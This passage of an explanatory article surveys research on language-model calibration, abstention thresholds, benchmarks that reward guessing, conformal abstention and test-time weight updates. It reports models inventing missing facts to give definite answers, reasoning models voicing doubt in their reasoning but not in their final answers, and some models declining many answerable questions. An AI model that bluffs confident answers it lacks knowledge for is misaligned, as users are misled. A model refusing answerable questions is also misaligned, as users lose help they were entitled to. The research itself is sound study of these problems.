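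The same experiments included Rewarding Doubt, an earlier method that uses a logarithmic score with no separate reward for correctness. It calibrated Mistral about as well, but the model's accuracy on one of the outside question sets fell from 42% to 19%. Tan and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to expect such losses.

### When the knowledge is missing

Good transfer between datasets does not show that self-assessment works on unfamiliar inputs, because a new dataset can consist largely of questions the model can answer. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) comes closer to a test because it directly estimates whether the model knows the answer. Trained only on trivia, it reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on programming problems, 0.62 on school mathematics and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a story. Its scores for the stories were uniformly low, even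 where the model would have succeeded. Adding arithmetic, programming and stories to the training data raised the AUROC on school mathematics, which was still held out, to 0.75.

A model trained to predict whether it will answer correctly might only learn which questions are hard for all models. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so its predictions contain some information about the particular model.

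P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a document that answered the question, and it changed appropriately with good and bad hints on mathematics problems, although training had included neither documents nor hints. For the bakery question, confidence should likewise be low at first and rise once the parish archive is in the prompt.

Self-assessment can therefore detect missing knowledge, but it is much less able to detect a false belief, because the model has nothing to check the belief against. The large errors on TruthfulQA and the weakness of Cheang and colleagues' probes on false associations are consistent with this. After an election replaces a mayor, for example, a frozen model gives the old mayor's name and checks that answer against the same outdated information. Reasoning can help a little. If the model has learned that mayors change every few years and that its own information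 has a cutoff date, it can lower its confidence without knowing who won.

The same kind of general knowledge limits what calibration can mean for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model guesses the opening years of 100 village bakeries and gets three right. A model trained with a Brier reward could learn to state 3% confidence for each guess, which would be perfectly calibrated and would warn every user that the answer is probably wrong. But nothing in its weights distinguishes the three correct years from the other 97, so no way of asking will reveal which ones are right.

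## Deciding when to decline an answer

If a model dates a bakery to 1931 with a stated confidence of 3%, a hurried user may copy the date and ignore the percentage. The developer can instead make the model decline to answer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with how helpful a right one is.

### The answering threshold

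Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t lies between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p exceeds t, so t is the confidence above which answering pays. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points and the expected score is 4p − 3. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. (Kang and colleagues' rewards corresponded to t = 0.6.)

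The right penalty varies by use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. The rule also assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated. If a model reports 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, it will answer when t is 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

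Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A wrong answer then scores no lower than an abstention, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades chat responses on a ten-point scale, where an admission of ignorance may get 3 or 4 points and a fair answer with some invented facts gets 5 or 6.

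Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers choose training data, methods and models partly by these scores. They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors.

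Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes, as students do in exams that deduct points for errors. They want this change in the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests have little influence compared with hundreds of accuracy scores.

Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the questions stated no penalty for errors, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% in Gemini's case. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the safeguard raised every model's score, including GPT-5's from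 0.18 to 0.30.

The safeguard also raised the scores when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case the researchers had changed it to pick the better of two answers and never abstain. The models were poor at following high thresholds. When the stated rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

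The incentive to guess depends on the question format. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that random guessing always beats abstaining on multiple-choice tests, but that guessing on open questions helps only if the model has some information about the answer. A blind guess at the year a bakery opened, for example, would rarely earn a point. The paper also notes that changing how a benchmark is scored directly changes training only if the benchmark is also used as training data.

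Another objection is that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model could learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and also that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained is crude. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about a birthday, but it fits none of the three categories well.

The claim that developers reject safeguards because of accuracy scores is the least tested part of the argument. The experiment shows that these scores penalise one safeguard, but not how often developers reject such safeguards for that reason. OpenAI released a model that was slightly less accurate than its predecessor and abstained much more often, so pressure from leaderboards doesn't always stop developers from releasing such models.

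### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective error, provided the confidence signal ranks wrong answers below right ones. A later SimpleQA run by Kalai and colleagues shows the trade in one model, because they tested it both with no scoring rule and with an instruction never to abstain:

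| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini, never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 79% |

When told to answer everything, GPT-5-mini gave 5.8 percentage points more right answers and 55.9 points more wrong ones. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so they were useful only to a user whose threshold was below 9%. Even the cautious version was wrong in more than half of its answers, far too often for a threshold of 75%.

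When a model has a weak confidence signal, declining to answer can reduce coverage without reducing the error rate. The ten answers used earlier to illustrate ECE had an AUROC of 0.52. If that model gave only its five most confident answers, two would be wrong, the same 40% error rate as for all ten.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Even if a model's confidence scores are poorly calibrated, a developer can use examples to choose the score below which the model declines to answer. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for doing this with a guaranteed error rate. Its best-known form outputs a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi Yadkori et al., 2024) uses a variant that decides whether to show a single answer.

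Suppose the developer of the help service wants users to see a wrong answer on at most 5% of questions. The developer takes 99 past questions that were not used in training, has the model answer them, and checks the answers. Each question's score is the model's confidence in its answer if that answer was wrong, and 0 if it was right, so a high score marks a confident error.

The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

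k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where n is the number of held-out questions, α is the error rate allowed, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. The 95th-lowest of 99 scores is the fifth-highest, so the threshold is the confidence of the fifth most confident error. If that is 0.88, the model answers new questions only when its confidence is above 0.88.

A wrong answer reaches a user only if the new question's score exceeds the threshold, which would place that score among the five highest of all 100. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that a user sees a wrong answer is at most 5%.

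The 5% limit on wrong answers holds for any confidence signal, but with a bad signal the service answers fewer questions. If five of the held-out errors had a confidence of 0.99 or more, as can easily happen with a post-trained model, the service could answer only when its confidence was above 0.99. The 5% is a share of all questions, including declined ones, so if the service answers half of its questions, up to 10% of its answers may be wrong.

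### When new questions differ from the held-out ones

The argument about the 100 places fails once new questions stop resembling the held-out ones. Suppose the help service chooses a threshold at which users see wrong answers to 2% of ordinary questions and 20% of tax questions. When tax questions make up 2% of the total, the overall rate is 2.4%, within a target of 2.5%. In the week before the tax deadline, they make up 40% and the overall rate rises to 9.2%. Even in ordinary weeks, the guarantee covers only the average, and people who ask about tax see wrong answers at eight times the target rate.

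A shift does no damage if the model's confidence drops along with its accuracy, because the model then declines the questions it would have got wrong. The harmful errors are those the model makes while its confidence is still above the threshold for answering, such as giving the old mayor's name after an election.

If only the mix of questions has changed, and the developer knows the new mix, giving the held-out tax questions more weight can repair the threshold. Adaptive conformal inference needs no description of the shift. In a simple version, the threshold τ moves after every question:

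τ_(i+1) = τ_i + η(e_i − α),

where e_i is 1 if the user received a wrong answer to question i and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.01, each visible error raises the threshold by 0.0095, and every other question lowers it by 0.0005.

Adding up these steps over N questions gives

average error = α + (τ_(N+1) − τ_1)/(ηN).

The threshold can't rise much above 1, because at that point the model declines every question and makes no further visible errors. If the threshold starts at 0.88, the average error over 10,000 questions is therefore at most 5.13%, even if new questions don't resemble old ones.

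The method restores the error rate over the long run, but it may do so by making the model decline almost everything. It can also be slow to react. If τ has fallen to 0.30 during a quiet month, about 70 errors beyond the 5% allowance can reach users before the service stops answering.

The method also needs to know whether each answer it showed was wrong. Declined questions need no check, because e_i is 0 for them. Users often can't tell whether an answer was wrong, and a tax office may take months to reject a form based on a wrong one. If users report only a third of the errors they receive, the method will hold reported errors at 5% while the true rate is about 15%. A developer can pay experts to check a random sample of answers, but the threshold then adjusts more slowly.

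### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models decline to answer. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some concern facts that have changed since training. Others lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its drug dose. A smaller model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

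Larger Llama models abstained barely more often than smaller ones. On questions whose answers had changed since training, the models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to abstain less. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily safer for a user who asks about a newly elected mayor.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length with the instruction-tuned models from which they came, and found that abstention dropped by 24% on average. It dropped even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had removed necessary information. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer. They expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, from the same year, also concludes that reasoning models represent internally that a problem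 is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

Both reasoning models in the comparison had learned by imitating other models' written reasoning, so the result doesn't directly show what reinforcement learning does. Tülu 3's training stages give some evidence of its effect. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised abstention in most categories, though not for questions with missing details, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then lowered it. A model can learn to point out false premises and still become more certain of its wrong answers to ordinary trivia, so the early rise in abstention doesn't necessarily contradict *The Alignment Paradox*, in which Tülu 3's confident errors rose at every stage.

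A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in needless refusals. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model, declined to answer most SimpleQA questions without being told to, so training a model to reason does not necessarily make it less likely to abstain.

### Current models on factual questions

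The bakery question is answerable, but the model doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures abstention on such questions. Its 6,000 difficult questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it corresponds to a threshold of 50%. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Artificial Analysis later reported a score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test. That score could mean 44% right and the rest declined, or 72% right and 28% wrong.

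The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 with 57% right answers and a net score of 20, which leaves 37% wrong and 6% declined or partly right. Its hallucination rate is 37/43, or 86%, although only 37% of its responses were wrong. On a later list, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if it can answer very few.

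The table compares the three outcomes. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates, and one row doesn't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. The first two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, which removed questions that had become too easy. The next three use the original version, and their Gemini 3 figures come from an earlier Artificial Analysis list.

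| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 42% |

(Selective error here leaves out partly right answers.)

Accuracy barely changed from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 22%. Google evidently got the model to decline many questions it would have answered wrongly, with almost no loss of right answers.

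Which of the first two models is better depends on how heavily the user penalizes wrong answers. Fable 5.1 gives more right answers, and it scores higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. With a penalty of 3 points, Gemini 4 Carbon would average about 0.45 per question and Fable 5.1 only 0.02, barely more than it would get by declining every question. The prompt didn't mention such a penalty, though, and Fable 5.1 might answer more cautiously if it did.

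Developers' system cards report similar tests. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial web version of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model answered 60.1% of an internal set of hard questions correctly, was unsure on 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong, for a selective error of 31%. Anthropic wrote and graded this test, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

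Recent models have become better at declining questions they can't answer, at least when a prompt asks them to. The benchmark provides less evidence about how models handle facts that change after training, since fewer than 2% of the questions in its original version had answers that first became available in 2025.

### The cost of declining too often

A model that declined every question would score zero on AA-Omniscience, which would have put it fourth out of 36 at the launch. Zero is a generous score for a model that nobody would use. If each refusal costs the user d points, for example because they have to phone a human adviser, and a wrong answer costs L points, answering pays when

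p > (L − d)/(1 + L).

With L = 3 the threshold is 75% if refusals cost nothing, but it falls to 50% if each costs one point.

A test can measure needless refusals only if it includes questions the model should answer as well as questions it should decline. *Know2Guess* (2026) uses both kinds to test small open models. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of the answerable ones. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the questions it should have and about 6% of the answerable ones. It still answered only 48% of the answerable questions correctly, so declining appropriately did not make up for missing knowledge.

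Larger models can also be very cautious. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. The paper treats this as over-abstention, but declining is a fault only when the model would have answered correctly, and the refusal rate does not show how often that was the case. The paper recommends that a model that declines tell the user where to find the answer. If asked about a village bakery, for example, it could suggest the parish archive.

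## Updating weights while the model is in use

If a model with frozen weights names a former mayor as the current one today, it will do the same tomorrow, however many users object. Test-time training removes this limit by using the inputs a model is processing to update some of its weights. Developers mostly avoid live updates because they are hard to test and users can abuse them, so nearly all the evidence comes from research on small and medium-sized models.

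Weight updates during use can have different aims. A model reading a Victorian novel can adapt to its style and expect words like "parlour". A model shown a page from the town hall can store a fact, such as the new mayor's name. A model that handles thousands of tax questions can get better at answering them. Success at one aim is weak evidence of success at the others, because a model can pick up the style of a page without retaining any fact on it.

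### Where the loss comes from

The basic step is the same as in ordinary training:

W ← W − η∇L(W).

W stands for the weights that may change, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With η at 0.01, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 becomes 0.48.

In pretraining, the right answer is the next token in the text. When a user asks when the village bakery opened, the question doesn't come with a right answer, so the loss has to come from the input, the model's own output or later feedback. Niu and colleagues list five kinds of signal: the model's entropy or confidence, the consistency of its answers when the input changes slightly, its reconstruction of parts of the input, labels it generates, and feedback from tools, environments or users.

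Only the input and outside feedback can contain a fact that the model lacks. Training on a signal computed from the model's own answers can reinforce an error. For example, suppose a model is asked when a bakery opened, and it gives 1931 a probability of 40% and spreads the rest over many other years. A loss that penalises entropy will usually raise the probability of 1931, whether or not the bakery opened that year.

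### Fitting the style of a document

When a user pastes in a long contract, a model can train on it while reading, because each token is the correct prediction from the tokens before it. Researchers call this dynamic evaluation, and Krause and colleagues showed in 2018 that it improves next-token prediction. In October 2026, Saka tested it on current models (*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, 2026).

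Saka split each book into chunks of 128 tokens. Saka took one gradient step on the loss for each chunk only after the model had predicted it, so every score measured the prediction of unseen text. In the last quarter of the network, the step changed part of the MLP layers, which process each token separately. The model could attend directly to only about the previous 2,000 tokens. Saka restored the original weights before each new document.

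The updates lowered the loss by 5–8% in models with standard attention. On 20 books, they cut the small model Qwen3-1.7B's loss per token from 3.093 to 2.922, which raised the typical probability of the correct next token from 4.5% to 5.4%. Giving the frozen model all 32,000 tokens only reduced the loss to 3.091. The updates made reading take about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.

In two hybrid models, the loss fell by less than 1%. These models replace most of their attention with layers that keep a running table of associations and correct it after every token. This correction closely resembles a gradient step, so Saka argues that an actual gradient step can add little. The comparison of Qwen3-4B with the hybrid Qwen3.5-4B does not fully isolate this cause, because the two come from different releases and may also have been trained differently.

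Saka then tested whether the updated weights retained what the documents said. The model answered questions with the whole document in its prompt, with only the last 2,000 tokens, and with those 2,000 tokens after its weights were updated on the whole document. The questions in RULER and BABILong are about details in long texts, and in the court test the model has to identify the subject of a US Supreme Court opinion.

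| Test and model | Whole document | Last part only | Last part, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, Qwen3-4B | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| RULER, Qwen3.8-27B (hybrid) | 87% | 40% | 38% |
| BABILong, Qwen3-4B | 39% | 11% | 12% |
| BABILong, Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 23% | 23% |
| Court opinions, Qwen3.8-27B | 65% | 40% | 40% |

The updates recovered essentially none of the lost accuracy. On another benchmark, a gain of 5 points on 60 questions shrank to 1.3 points on 149. Saka's explanation is that these gradient steps shift the model's output toward the document's vocabulary, names and formatting. After training on the parish archive, a model would be more likely to write "bakehouse" but would not connect the bakery on Mill Street with its opening year.

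### Models trained to use their updates

Nothing in the training of Saka's models had prepared them for these updates. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, introduced a method, TTT-E2E, that prepares a model for them. Ordinary training looks for starting weights W_0 that predict well as they are. TTT-E2E looks for starting weights that predict well after the updates, by minimising

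(1/T) · Σ ℓ_t(W_(t−1)),

where T is the number of tokens, ℓ_t is the loss on token t, and W_(t−1) are the weights after training on the tokens before it. Training must therefore calculate how a change in W_0 would affect every later update, which requires gradients of gradients. In a toy model with no attention, updates without this preparation barely improved prediction, while TTT-E2E predicted almost as well as a model with full attention.

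The full-size version has three billion weights. It attends to the last 8,000 tokens and updates its weights after every 1,000. On texts of 128,000 tokens, it had a lower loss than a model that attends to the whole text and ran 2.7 times as fast. Most of its advantage in loss came from tokens early in the text, so a better memory for distant passages cannot explain it.

The team also hid a pass-key in a long text and asked for it. TTT-E2E found it 100% of the time in texts of 8,000 tokens, 46% in 16,000, 24% in 32,000, 13% in 64,000 and 6% in 128,000. For the four longer texts, these rates are close to the share of the text that the last 8,000 tokens make up (50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%), so the model evidently found the key when it was still within reach of attention and almost never otherwise. Full attention found it 99% of the time even in the longest text. Saka lists TTT-E2E among the methods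 with reported retrieval gains, but this test shows none.

Other designs train the changing weights to store associations. In Titans and Nested Learning, as Tandon and colleagues describe this family, a layer turns each token into a key k and a value v, and a small network g inside the layer takes a gradient step on

‖g(k; W) − v‖².

When a similar key appears later, the network should produce something close to the stored value.

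Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, get a similar effect from a matrix that ordinary models already have in their MLP layers. If z is the activation entering that matrix and v is a target computed from the tokens that come next, the update is

W ← W + η v zᵀ.

For a later activation z′, the update adds η(z·z′)v to the layer's output. If the text contains "the bakery on Mill Street opened in 1928" and "the bakery on Mill Street opened in" occurs again, z′ resembles z and the output shifts toward "1928". Feng and colleagues prove that the score of the correct token rises on average while other scores hardly change, assuming that unrelated tokens contribute nothing on average.

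Feng and colleagues continued training Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion tokens, with and without this mechanism. The updates raised RULER accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens of context and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, but lowered it slightly at 4,000. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) uses a different target, the hidden state that the network computes at the next token. This method, TTT-NTP, raised average RULER scores by 2.9 to 4.1 points over the released versions of four models.

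In the same comparison, In-Place TTT scored below all four released models. However, Ouyang and colleagues gave each model only 0.1 to 2 billion tokens of extra training, and three of the four also got worse with that training alone, without any updates during use. The comparison shows that TTT-NTP does better with little extra training, but it does not contradict the original In-Place results. On 215 questions about real long documents, TTT-NTP raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 25.6% to 31.2%, but extra training alone raised it to 29.3%, which is four fewer correct answers than with TTT-NTP.

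In most of these tests the model could still attend to the document, so the gains may come from making better use of text it could already see. Feng and colleagues also trained models from scratch whose attention covered only a limited window. At 8,000 tokens, the updates raised such a model's RULER score from 9.9% to 26.8%, compared with 38.1% for full attention without updates. At 16,000 tokens, they raised it only from 5.1% to 7.6%. This is some evidence that prepared weights can hold a few facts from outside the attention window. All these systems also return to their starting weights after each document, so nothing they learn carries over to a user's next session.

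### Examples that the model finds or writes

A system can also retrieve texts similar to the input and fine-tune on them before answering, as Hardt and Sun proposed in 2024. If a retrieved text contains the answer, putting that text in the prompt is simpler than fine-tuning on it, so this method suits style and skill better than single facts.

When a model trains on passages from a long document, the choice of passages affects how well the training works. In the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, training on passages sampled from the prompt changed average RULER scores by between −4.7 and +0.6 points. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the model first selects the passages relevant to the question, and reports that this selection is key to making such training effective.

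In SEAL, a 2025 method by Zweiger and colleagues, the model writes its own fine-tuning data. Given the parish archive, for instance, it might write "When did the bakery on Mill Street open? In 1928" and train on that. Training on self-written examples can fail even when the fact is right. In a small test by Saka, Qwen3-4B answered 50% of rephrased questions correctly after training on single facts, but only 27% when the training text also included three question-and-answer pairs that the model had written. Saka did not run SEAL itself, so this result applies only to this simpler use of self-written examples.

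Khan, Ramji and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, avoid gradient steps during use by training a second network to produce LoRA weights directly from a question. They trained it on about 1.3 million examples from mathematics, coding, science and medicine. The network can also produce several sets of weights, and the resulting answers are then put to a vote. Such a network can bring out a skill that suits the question, but it cannot infer the bakery's opening year from a question that does not contain it, unless the year is already in the weights.

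### Storing facts and rules

Saka tested fact storage directly by training models on individual statements. One pass over a statement had no effect, so the main tests used twenty passes. Qwen3-4B learned altered versions of known facts, and the larger hybrid model received 100 edits from another dataset.

| Model and format of the question | Fact in the prompt | Fact in the weights, same wording | Fact in the weights, rephrased |
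|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, plain text | 83% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, plain question and answer | 53% | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, chat format | 80% | 30% | 30% |

The last two rows use the same updated weights. In the layout used for training, recall from the weights was better than from the prompt. In the chat format that assistants use, recall from the weights dropped to 30%, compared with 80% when the fact was in the prompt. The model had learned to complete a particular pattern of text more than it had learned the fact.

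The training also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 86.5% to 48.5% after the model had stored 30 facts one after another. Solutions that left out the marker showing the final answer accounted for 24 of those 38 points, and a more lenient count put the fall at 14 points. With a learning rate one-fifth as large, the model recalled less than half as many facts and still lost 36 points on the strict count. The drop in mathematics and the 30% recall come from different models, so they do not show a trade-off within one model.

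A different loss worked much better for rules. Saka gave a model a rule for sorting groups of three whole numbers and had it label new groups with the rule in its prompt. He then trained LoRA weights so that the model gave the same label probabilities without the rule. On 100 such problems, Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.83 after training, compared with 0.84 with the rule in its prompt and 0.54 before training. A hybrid model reached 0.88 both after training and with the rule in its prompt. Training on the text of the rule left Qwen3-8B at 0.50, although it could recite the rule perfectly. In a related run, the new method changed the GSM8K score by no more than 1.5 points.

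This method, context distillation, copies what the model can already do with the right prompt. It saves space in the prompt but does not by itself raise the model's ability. On a multiple-choice test of legal rulings, training on the model's own labels changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 69.0% to 65.5%, while training on 1,024 correct labels raised it to 77.5%. To improve the help service's tax answers, someone would likewise have to supply correct ones. Saka recommends keeping facts in an external store that the model reads through its prompt.

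### Training on the majority answer

If no correct labels exist, a model can vote on them. Zuo and colleagues proposed test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, in 2025. The model answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. In the notation of *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the label for K answers a_1 to a_K is

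ŷ = argmax_a Σ_k 1[a_k = a],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches ŷ and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the bakery opened in 1928, but the model answers 1931 seven times out of ten and 1928 the other three. The majority answer, 1931, becomes the label, so the seven false answers earn a reward of 1 and the three true ones earn 0. GRPO, the algorithm that TTRL uses, subtracts the average reward of 0.7 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.46. Each 1931 answer gets +0.65 and each 1928 answer −1.53, so the update makes the false year more likely and the true one less likely.

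If the model answers 1931 with a probability of 70% and each update multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5 (an illustrative figure), the probability rises to 78%, 84%, 89% and then 92%. The error also becomes harder to reverse, because the chance that at least six of ten answers are 1931 rises from 85% at the start to 99% after two updates. Semantic entropy drops from 0.61 to 0.27 over the four updates, so a detector based on it would rate the false answer as increasingly reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and finds that the share of questions with a false majority rises sharply with difficulty.

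The same process helps when the right answer is the most common one. If a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time and scatters its errors over many other answers, training can move most of its samples to the right one. TTRL therefore mainly brings the accuracy of a single answer up to that of a vote, without adding facts to the model. This is a real gain on mathematics problems, where mistakes often differ from one attempt to the next.

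A wrong label can also do less harm than it seems. Suppose ten answers are all wrong. Three of them agree on 1931, which becomes the label, and the other seven all differ. Those seven correctly earn 0, so 70% of the rewards are right. *TRUER* (2026) calls this the "lucky hit" effect and warns that high reward accuracy can hide a wrong consensus. In this example, the three answers that agree still gain probability.

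Weak majorities are risky because they produce large updates. If a share s of the answers matches the label, GRPO gives each matching answer an advantage of √((1 − s)/s). This is 2.0 when two of ten agree and 0.65 when seven do. When all ten agree, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Hi-TTRL* (2026) reports this pattern in a small mathematics model. Questions with little agreement produced unreliable labels and large updates, while those with strong agreement produced reliable labels but left little to learn. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the label for some questions may change when the model answers again.

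In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) accept a majority answer as a label only if it meets strict criteria, and use the model's uncertainty to mark some answers as probably wrong. This should stop many updates based on two or three matching answers, but a strong false majority could still pass. The post-trained models in *The Alignment Paradox* often repeated a false name, so such majorities may be common on factual questions. Running code can expose a false majority in mathematics, as *Tool Verification* proposes, but in the bakery example only an outside record could do so.

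### Learning from its own text

Some systems also train on the text they generate. TTT-E2E, for example, takes a gradient step each time its output fills a batch of 1,000 tokens. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) studied what happens when this continues for a long time in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*. Each model read 8,000 tokens of a real book and then generated about 105,000 tokens, with passages of real text inserted along the way to test it. One version kept the updates from its own text and the other discarded them.

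Keeping the updates made the models worse at predicting human writing. Loss rose by 3.01 in a model of the 125-million-parameter class, 6.00 in one of 760 million and 0.40 in one of three billion. An increase of 3.01 divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 20. By the end, almost all of the text produced by the 125-million-parameter model was repetition. Ordinary gradient updates raised Qwen3-4B's loss by 1.23, although the same updates lowered it by 0.17 when the model trained on real text.

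To find the cause, Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy generate the text while another copy learned from it. This removed more than 98% of the damage in the two smaller models. The damage therefore arose because each update changed the model that wrote the next piece of training text, and the generated text itself did little harm. An early test would have missed this because the two versions stayed close for the first 8,000 generated tokens.

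### Forgetting and the methods against it

The update formula of In-Place TTT shows how catastrophic forgetting can arise. Storing v for the activation z also changes the output for any other activation z′ by η(z·z′)v, which is zero only if z and z′ are orthogonal.

Facts interfere with one another in the same way. In Saka's tests, Qwen3-4B answered 50% of rephrased questions about a fact it had learned alone, but only 23% after it had learned 30 facts in a row. It answered rephrased questions about the first ten facts as well as those about the last ten.

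Resetting the weights after each document prevents lasting damage, but the model also loses what it learned from the document. Luo and colleagues tried resetting them after every eight chunks of a long text, which reduced the extra loss at 125 million parameters from 3.01 to 0.18 but kept only 44% of the benefit of training on real text. Another approach is to limit which weights can change. Tandon and colleagues update only the last quarter of the network's blocks and give each of those blocks a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

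Real text can also interrupt the harmful loop. When Luo and colleagues replaced 33 of the 105 generated chunks with real ones, about 6% of the damage remained if the real chunks were evenly spaced, compared with 60% if the same chunks were grouped into bursts. Their strongest method, which tests each proposed update on independent real text before keeping it, almost eliminated the damage in the two smaller models while preserving the benefit of real text. For the help service, the equivalent would be to test each update on known-answer questions about other subjects.

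The size of a weight change is a poor guide to the damage it does. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the copy that learned from a frozen generator moved further from its starting weights than the copy in the harmful loop. Saka's distilled rule also moved the weights more than the stored facts did, but it barely reduced mathematics performance. Limiting drift from the tested state, as the Oxford essay proposes, would therefore require measuring changes in behaviour as well as weights.

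The number of updates is no better a guide to accuracy. In *Beyond Update Counts*, a study from Meta, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared 24 schedules with the same number of updates and found accuracies between 19.7% and 34.2%. They recommend measuring separately whether a model learns something, whether it still recalls it later, and whether unrelated behaviour stays the same.

### New facts and hallucination

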